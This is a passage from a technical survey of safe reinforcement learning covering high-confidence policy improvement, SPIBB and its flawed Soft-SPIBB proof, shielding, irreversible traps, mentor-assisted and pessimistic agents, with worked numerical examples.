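1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy that should earn a high return and pass the test.
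3. Use the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's expected return that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if this bound is at least b. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found".

The separate test set matters because every test is another chance of error. If the algorithm tested two bad policies on the same data and accepted either one that passed, its error rate could be as high as 2δ.

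No recorded run used the candidate policy, so the third step reweights the runs, as COPTIMIST does. Each run's weight is the probability of its actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the baseline. If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to choose each of a run's ten actions, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data these methods need grows exponentially with the length of a run.

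Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the lower bound. The first makes no extra assumptions and was very cautious. In simulations that allowed a 5% error rate, it made no errors in 100,000 trials at any sample size. The other two use statistical approximations, so Thomas and colleagues call them "semi-safe". On the hill-climbing car task, the cautious bound led to a better policy after 900 recorded runs, while one of the approximate bounds needed as few as 50.

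The researchers also tested the method on a small grid and on an advertising task based on a large company's data. They set the floor to the initial policy's estimated return and δ to 5%. The algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time in the car task and never in the other two. These results depend on the future resembling the past, which may not be true of customers who see advertisements.

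A designer can repeat the procedure to keep improving a policy, but each round adds to the risk of approving a bad one. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the upper limit on the probability of approving at least one bad policy, however many rounds the designer ran. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit to kδ for k rounds. With δ at 5%, the limit for ten rounds is 50% instead of 10%.

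### Comparing both policies in the same model

Testing a new policy against the baseline can be too cautious if the test makes different assumptions about each policy. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which a new policy earns 1 more than the baseline at the first step. Both policies then reach the same state, whose uncertain value is either −10 or 10. The new policy's total is therefore −9 or 11, and the baseline's is −10 or 10.

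A standard test compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, and rejects the new policy. But the new policy earns 1 more in either case. Petrik and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement:

maximise over π the smallest value of J(π) − J(π_b) across all plausible models

The baseline scores 0, so the best policy scores at least 0. If the true environment is among the plausible models, that policy is at least as good as the baseline.

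The best policy may have to be random. Suppose one change gains 1 in the first of two models and nothing in the second, while another change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin toss gains an average of 0.5 in either model.

The problem is NP-hard, so the researchers also propose a faster approximation, which assumes that the estimated effects of the baseline's own actions are exactly right. They tested it on a simulated website, averaging over 40 runs, and on a task of buying and selling energy with a battery, averaging over 5. Of the methods tested, it usually improved on the baseline most, especially when data was scarce. Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation ignores uncertainty altogether if the baseline tries every action in every state, even when it tries some of them very rarely.

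### Copying the baseline where data is scarce

Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever well-sampled action looks best.

The draft paper illustrates this with four actions in one state. The data contains too few examples of actions 1 and 4.

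| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant | Ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but that may come from one or two lucky runs. Ordinary learning would always choose it, while SPIBB keeps its probability at 20%. The looser variant lets the new policy reduce the probability of a poorly sampled action but not increase it. It often did better in experiments, although the guarantee doesn't cover it.

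For SPIBB itself, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ and a margin of

ε = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2ˢ/δ)) − G

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions (the exponent of 2 is also S), and V is an upper limit on the size of an expected return. G is how much the new policy improves on the baseline in the model estimated from the data. Halving the first term takes four times as many samples.

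Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, calculated what this means for a small simulated task. A person in a boat earns more reward the closer they stay to a waterfall, but going over it sends them back to the start. The river has 25 positions, and the person has five actions. With V at 20, γ at 0.95 and δ at 0.05, a margin of 8 requires a threshold of about 2.1 million samples, so SPIBB could change how often the person takes an action in a given position only if the recorded data contained about that many samples of the action there. (The paper prints 1.8 million, which matches a δ of 0.95.)

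Even then, a margin of 8 would be large. The baseline in this test earned 29.5, so the guarantee would allow a new policy that earned only 73% as much. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the boat goes over the waterfall.

In practice, researchers choose much smaller thresholds. Scholl and colleagues used 7 when they tuned SPIBB for performance on this task. With that threshold, the first term of the formula is about 4,350, although returns can only range from 0 to 80. The formula therefore guarantees nothing, and the case for SPIBB at such thresholds depends on experiments.

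To test SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for a 5 × 5 grid and trained a policy on each. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but often produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline had taken some actions only once or twice. SPIBB's worst 1% of policies almost always matched or beat the baseline, with slight exceptions when both the threshold and the dataset were small.

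That worst 1% consists of policies trained on unlucky datasets, and each policy's score is still its average return. The experiment therefore measures parametric uncertainty and doesn't show how low the return from a single run can be.

In randomly generated environments, only the SPIBB methods were safe by the researchers' standard when the baseline was nearly optimal. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning from small datasets did better because almost any change was an improvement.

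In another experiment, a neural network steered a simulated helicopter, with 300 training runs. Ordinary deep learning made the policy worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB improved the average, and with a threshold of at least 8 it also improved the worst 10% of results. Exact counts don't work when positions and speeds vary continuously, so SPIBB counted similar states instead.

### A safety proof that failed

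SPIBB's threshold is abrupt because one more sample can determine whether the policy may change an action's probability. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the threshold with a limit on the total change to the policy in each state. Changing the probability of a poorly sampled action uses up more of this limit. The resulting Soft-SPIBB algorithms performed well, and the paper stated that they were provably safe. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) repeated the claim.

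Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof relied on an assumption that doesn't hold in general, namely that uncertainty grows by a factor of less than 1/γ, on average, from one step to the next. Suppose the data contains 100 examples of an action that leads to one of four states with equal probability. Each of those states then appears about 25 times. The measure of uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the count, so it doubles. With γ at 0.95, the assumption allows it to grow by only about 5%.

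This counter-example isn't unusual, because many actions have several possible outcomes. If the discount factor γ is above about 0.71, two equally likely outcomes are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues also checked the type of random environment used in experiments by Nadjahi and colleagues. For γ above 0.6, they never found a baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere.

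They repaired the algorithm by requiring the new policy, in every state, to favour actions that earned at least as much on average in the recorded runs as the baseline's usual mix of actions. They then proved a new guarantee, which requires the recorded returns used for each estimate to be independent.

The table shows how the repaired algorithm performed on the river task with the tighter of two statistical bounds. It also shows results for DUIPI, an older method that estimates the variance of each action's value. Each figure for the worst 1% comes from 10,000 trials.

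| Recorded steps | Repaired algorithm: worst 1% | Repaired algorithm: guaranteed | DUIPI: worst 1% | DUIPI: estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

DUIPI's bound became useful with a million steps, but it relies on approximations that may be wrong. The repaired algorithm's guarantee stayed well below the baseline's 29.5 however much data it had, because the researchers fixed the margin at 8. The bounds held in every trial, although they only had to hold in 99% of them, which suggests they were too loose.

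The failed proof doesn't mean that Soft-SPIBB is dangerous. In the tests tuned for performance, the original algorithm did slightly better than the repaired one, and a variant with no proof did best of the SPIBB family. But good test results couldn't reveal the error in the proof, so anyone who chose Soft-SPIBB for its guarantee had only the experiments to rely on. A designer who needs a guarantee should check whether its assumptions hold for the task.

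### Newer bounds and tests

SPIBB's guarantee requires especially many samples when there are many states, because it contains the term 2ˢ. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives a newer formula without this term. With a missing square restored, the new formula lowers the threshold for the river task from about 2.1 million samples to about 1.2 million.

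The proposed method saves data by pooling samples. If the chance of slipping is the same everywhere on an icy grid, for example, every step provides information about every square. In tests on five environments with 1,024 random seeds each, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100 in some environments, as did removing actions that could never be optimal. Pooling also made some of the worst results worse, because one wrong estimate then affects many states. A higher threshold reduced this effect.

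The guarantees remained loose. For a simulated taxi, the best bound known at the time allowed a loss of about 2,895 at 95% confidence, and the observed losses were well below that.

Other recent work applies the same principle to different problems. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets an algorithm decline to choose in uncertain cases and use the baseline instead. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method kept the rate of wrongly approved policies at or below 5%. *Deep SPI* (2025) extends improvement bounds to learned models of the environment.

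*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) considers language models that generate N answers and keep the one with the best score. Its rule uses more than one answer only if the lower bound on the improvement is positive. The no-harm guarantee is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. "Harm" means a lower average score, so a rare dangerous answer could still get through.

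### Adding a separate test for harm

A designer can apply the same kind of test to several measures. *SNPL* (2025) chooses a policy that improves one main measure, and returns to the baseline if the lower bound for any other measure fails the test. If one of those measures were the crash rate, the test would also cover the risk of a crash during a run.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SPIBB only assumes that its baseline is safe and doesn't guarantee that the new policy is actually safe. They combine SPIBB with a shield built from the recorded data. Like Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' robust shield, it assumes the worst case within a range around each estimated probability. It blocks an action if the agent would then be too unlikely to reach its target without entering an unsafe state. The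 guarantees on return and harm have separate confidence levels.

Showing that a policy rarely causes harm can take more data than guaranteeing its average return. With 1,000 recorded runs along B, ten of which ended in a crash, the lower bound on B's average return was well above the baseline's 90.9. For the same runs, the formula that Galesloot and colleagues use for their ranges gives an upper bound of 5.3% on the crash probability, at 95% confidence for this one probability. Lowering that bound to 2% would take about 18,400 runs with the same crash rate. Galesloot and colleagues note that other statistical methods may give narrower ranges.

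On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved average and worst-case returns, particularly with little data. It requires a list of unsafe states and knowledge of which transitions are possible. To keep the calculation manageable, it counts only the risk from the current state onwards, so small risks can add up to more than the limit over a whole run.

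## Irreversible harm and the point from which return is measured

A robot that breaks down permanently can't recover the return it loses. Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safety addresses this by requiring that the agent be able to get back to its starting state. Comparing returns can miss the loss entirely, depending on when the designer starts measuring.

### Measured from the start

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it works and γ is 0.99. If it works forever, its return is 100, which is also J*. If it is certain to burn out after 230 steps, its return is

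100 × (1 − 0.99²³⁰) ≈ 90.1

If κ is 90%, this robot counts as safe, but one that works forever at 89% of full speed does not. The race car in the tyre experiment acts 60 times a second, so 230 steps would take it less than four seconds.

Destruction after n steps removes a share γⁿ of the optimal return. With a γ of 0.99, raising κ, the required fraction of the optimal return, to 99% therefore only moves the earliest acceptable destruction to step 459. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) use "effective horizon" for the number of steps after which only a chosen small share of the total discount weight remains. For a share of 10% and the same γ, the horizon is 230 steps.

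Discounting shrinks penalties too, so a penalty for burning out after 1,000 steps would have to exceed about 230,000 to bring the return below 90.

### Measured from inside the trap

A trap is a state from which no policy can recover the return that was available before the agent entered it. Suppose the robot drives into a crater where it can earn at most 0.01 per step, for a total of at most 1 instead of 100. If it earns that 1, it retains 100% of the best return available from the crater.

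Designers often judge a learning agent by whether it is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap between the best achievable value and its own value shrinks to zero as it learns. Both values are measured from the agent's current position, given whatever has happened so far. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent in a trap is therefore acting optimally.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to regret measures with the same flaw. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). An agent that picks the wrong action has no further regret if the measure compares it only with policies that start from Hell.

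Requiring 90% of the best return from every state catches some late disasters. If the robot burns out at step 230 but could still have avoided it at step 200, it earns only 26% of the best return available from step 200, so it fails. But if its first action damages the cooling system and makes the burnout at step 230 unavoidable, it passes at every state. It earns 90.1% of the best return from the start and 100% from every later state, because by then no policy does better.

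### What remains achievable after an action

Berdoz and Wattenhofer, who consider an AI system that makes decisions for a society, propose a test of what each action leaves possible. A policy is δ-ω-safe if, in any current state, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every action the policy might choose:

E[best achievable W(s′)] ≥ ω

Here s′ is the next state, W(s′) is the expected discounted welfare from s′ onward, and ω is a fixed number that the designer chooses. The average is over the possible next states.

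Their near-optimality condition instead compares the policy's own welfare with the best achievable from the same state. A robot already in a crater passes if it does as well as it can from there, while a robot that idles on level ground fails. With ω at 80, the idle robot passes the new test because a better policy could still earn 100 later, but driving into the crater fails.

The test can restrict any existing policy, including one built on a language model:

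1. Use a model of the world to simulate what might follow each action, and ask a random sample of people to rate the outcomes.
2. Estimate the total welfare from taking the action and then acting as well as possible.
3. Permit the action only if the estimate is at least γω + U + α.
4. Remove all other actions and scale up the probabilities of those that remain. If none remain, stop acting.

Adding U, the highest welfare possible in one step, keeps an action from passing just because its immediate result is pleasant. The margin α allows for errors in the model and the samples. Unlike a shield, this method needs no list of unsafe states.

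The method needs a very accurate model. Berdoz and Wattenhofer warn that a poor one drastically reduces the number of permitted actions, until the policy takes no action at all. Suppose welfare ranges from 0 to 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so no estimate can exceed 100. If the model is wrong by half a percentage point about a single 50–50 event, their formula gives an α of at least 100, and no action passes even with ω at 0. With ω at 80, the largest tolerable error is about a tenth of a percentage point. Their proof that a near-optimal policy exists requires far more accuracy. It guarantees a policy within 10 of the optimum only if the error is no more than about 0.00025 percentage points.

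Even with a perfect model, the test has two gaps. One is that it averages over next states. An action with a 10% chance of destroying the robot leaves an average achievable return of 90, so it passes the test every time. But a robot that takes this action at every step lasts about ten steps and gets a return of about 9, which a return floor would easily rule out.

Discounting causes the other gap. After the robot damages the cooling system, it can still achieve a return of about 90, so that action is permitted too. About 70 steps later, the best achievable return falls below 80 and the robot has no permitted actions left, but stopping then doesn't prevent the burnout.

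### Asking a mentor

An agent cannot solve the Heaven or Hell problem by itself, because it can learn which action leads to Heaven only by trying one. Many algorithms avoid the problem by assuming ergodicity, which makes every error recoverable, or by starting with knowledge of the dangers. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor for help. The mentor, such as a human driver in an automated car, then shows the agent what they would do.

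In their model, the payoff on each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. Suppose the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent's payoff is 0.999 on each of 1,000 steps. The agent's average payoff is 99.9% of the mentor's, but the product of its payoffs is 0.37, so the agent has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe.

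Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. They proved that no algorithm can achieve both in general. In the worst case, an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, each with its own safe action, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and the agent makes enough of them to make catastrophe nearly certain.

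The positive result needs two main assumptions. First, the agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from examples. Formally, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how varied the policies' choices can be. The second assumption, "local generalisation", is that applying the mentor's advice from one situation to another changes the payoff by at most a constant times the distance between the situations.

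The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. If it has no record of the mentor choosing that action in a similar enough situation, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Learning keeps wrong predictions rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the loss from each one. Under the two assumptions, both regret and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks approach zero.

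The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. Plaut and colleagues run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and define regret as the difference between their expected total rewards over T steps, without discounting. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, which includes all the reward lost to the trap. They prove that regret and the number of questions can both grow more slowly than T, even when errors are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Local generalisation now has to hold for the transition probabilities.

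The theorem's regret bound is stricter in the long run than a requirement to earn a fixed fraction of the mentor's reward. Suppose the mentor earns 1 per step and never falls into a trap, and an agent that falls into one earns nothing afterwards. An agent with a 1% chance of falling into a trap on its first step loses, on average, about 1% of the total reward over T steps, so its regret grows in proportion to T. The theorem rules this out, but a requirement to earn at least 90% of the mentor's reward would allow even a 10% chance of falling into a trap on the first step.

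But the guarantee improves very slowly. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, halving the bound on average loss per step requires roughly 4 million times as many steps. The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, so an agent that matches a reckless mentor also has low regret.

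### Abstaining when there is no mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that the reward for committing changes gradually from one situation to the next, and that committing pays off in the most familiar situation. A situation's distance from the most familiar one measures how unfamiliar it is.

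Caution is provably necessary. An agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if the average distance is infinite, as it can be when extreme situations are common enough. But caution is not always enough. If every situation lies at distance T, the agent cannot tell whether committing is always good or always terrible, and no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

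Their algorithm abstains beyond a distance of ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. It divides the region within that distance into small boxes and commits in each one until the results show with high confidence that committing does harm there. Its regret grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of situations. The agent still makes harmful mistakes while it learns, but the distance limit bounds each expected loss.

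The model doesn't include traps, which are states the agent can't escape. Liaw and Plaut name them as a subject for future work. In their model, a loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 rounds, but the agent can make up for it in a long enough run. The method also requires that doing nothing be safe.

### Why guaranteed optimality is dangerous

An agent might instead explore until it has learned to act optimally. Cohen and colleagues argue that this goal is itself dangerous. Their main theorem has two premises:

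- In every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones with traps, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's own value from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1.
- In the true environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. They call this the No Heaven Assumption.

It follows that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", the paper's term for being unable to cause its own destruction.

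The argument starts from an imaginary world that matches the true one until the agent has tried some risky plan, say, ten times, and then gives maximal reward forever. An agent that stops at nine tries cannot tell the two worlds apart, so in the imaginary one it would miss this reward and fall short of optimal. The same applies to every later try, so to be optimal the agent must keep trying every plan for as long as it can. If one plan carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries.

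A weaker version covers agents whose gap shrinks only on average over time. Their destruction either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

Much depends on what counts as "incapacitated". A robot behind a solid guard rail may be unable to destroy itself but still able to do useful work. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer reach any state of destruction. This is plausible for an agent with broad powers, but less so for a machine with a narrow job.

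The paper considers only full optimality, but its argument also applies to a fraction of the optimal value. Suppose a designer wants an agent that eventually achieves at least 90% of the optimal value in every such environment, and that values in the true environment stay below 90% of the maximum. An agent that stopped trying a plan would then fall below 90% in the imaginary world, so the designer's agent must also keep trying everything.

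A designer can avoid this conclusion by not requiring the guarantee to hold in every environment. For example, an agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs may decide that the imaginary heaven is too unlikely to justify the risk and stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable.

Their own proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. It eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. In 20 simulated runs on a grid with traps, Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than each of three asymptotically optimal agents. It also earned more than its mentor, which avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe, so it could still enter a trap while pursuing reward.

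### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds protection against that kind of mistake. Its agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. It asks a mentor when the mentor's policy seems likely to earn much more, or when every policy has a worst-case return of zero.

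In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor for help approaches zero. This comparison also starts from the agent's current position, so by itself it does not rule out the agent entering a trap in which the mentor would do equally badly.

A separate theorem supplies the protection. Take any event that has never happened. The probability that the agent, acting without the mentor, is ever the first to cause it is at most

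(1 − β)/w

where w is the agent's initial belief in one particular model. That model matches the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as the event hasn't happened, no evidence can favour the true world over this model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the model in its set and avoids the event, although nobody has told it that the event is bad.

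The theorem requires the agent's set of models to contain both the true world and this doomed version of it, so recognising the event can't take more computation than the models allow. The results on performance and asking also require the mentor's policy to be among those the agent considers. True rewards must stay above some positive minimum. In general, the calculations are intractable.

The necessary pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million, keeping the probability below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. The theorem also treats good and bad novelties alike, and gives no protection against an event that has already happened once. Still, the agent isn't restricted to copying its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

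### Which change repairs which failure

The table applies four measures to robots that could earn 1 per step forever, with γ at 0.99 for the first three.

| Robot | 90% of the optimum from the start | 90% from every state | ω of 80 after every action | Share of the best undiscounted total over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns out after 230 steps, though it could avoid this until the last | passes | fails | fails | 23% |
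| Makes the same burnout unavoidable with its first action | passes | passes | passes until it is too late | 23% |
| Runs a 10% risk of destruction at every step | fails | fails | passes | 1% |
| Works at 80% of full speed forever | fails | fails | passes | 80% |

Without discounting, late disasters count fully, including those that an early action made unavoidable. Starting both policies from the same point before any trap ensures that falling into one counts against the agent. A test based on ω rejects actions that immediately ruin the robot's prospects and allows slow work, but it also needs a limit on accumulated risk. Even with these changes, the agent needs a mentor, an accurate model or other prior knowledge to know where the traps are.

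Even without discounting, a safety threshold set as a fraction of the optimal return permits irreversible harm. With κ at 90% over 1,000 steps, a robot can burn out at step 900 and still meet the threshold. It can also take a 10% risk of destruction on its first step, provided it works perfectly if it survives. To rule out that risk, the designer has to directly limit the probability of entering a trap, as δ-safety does.
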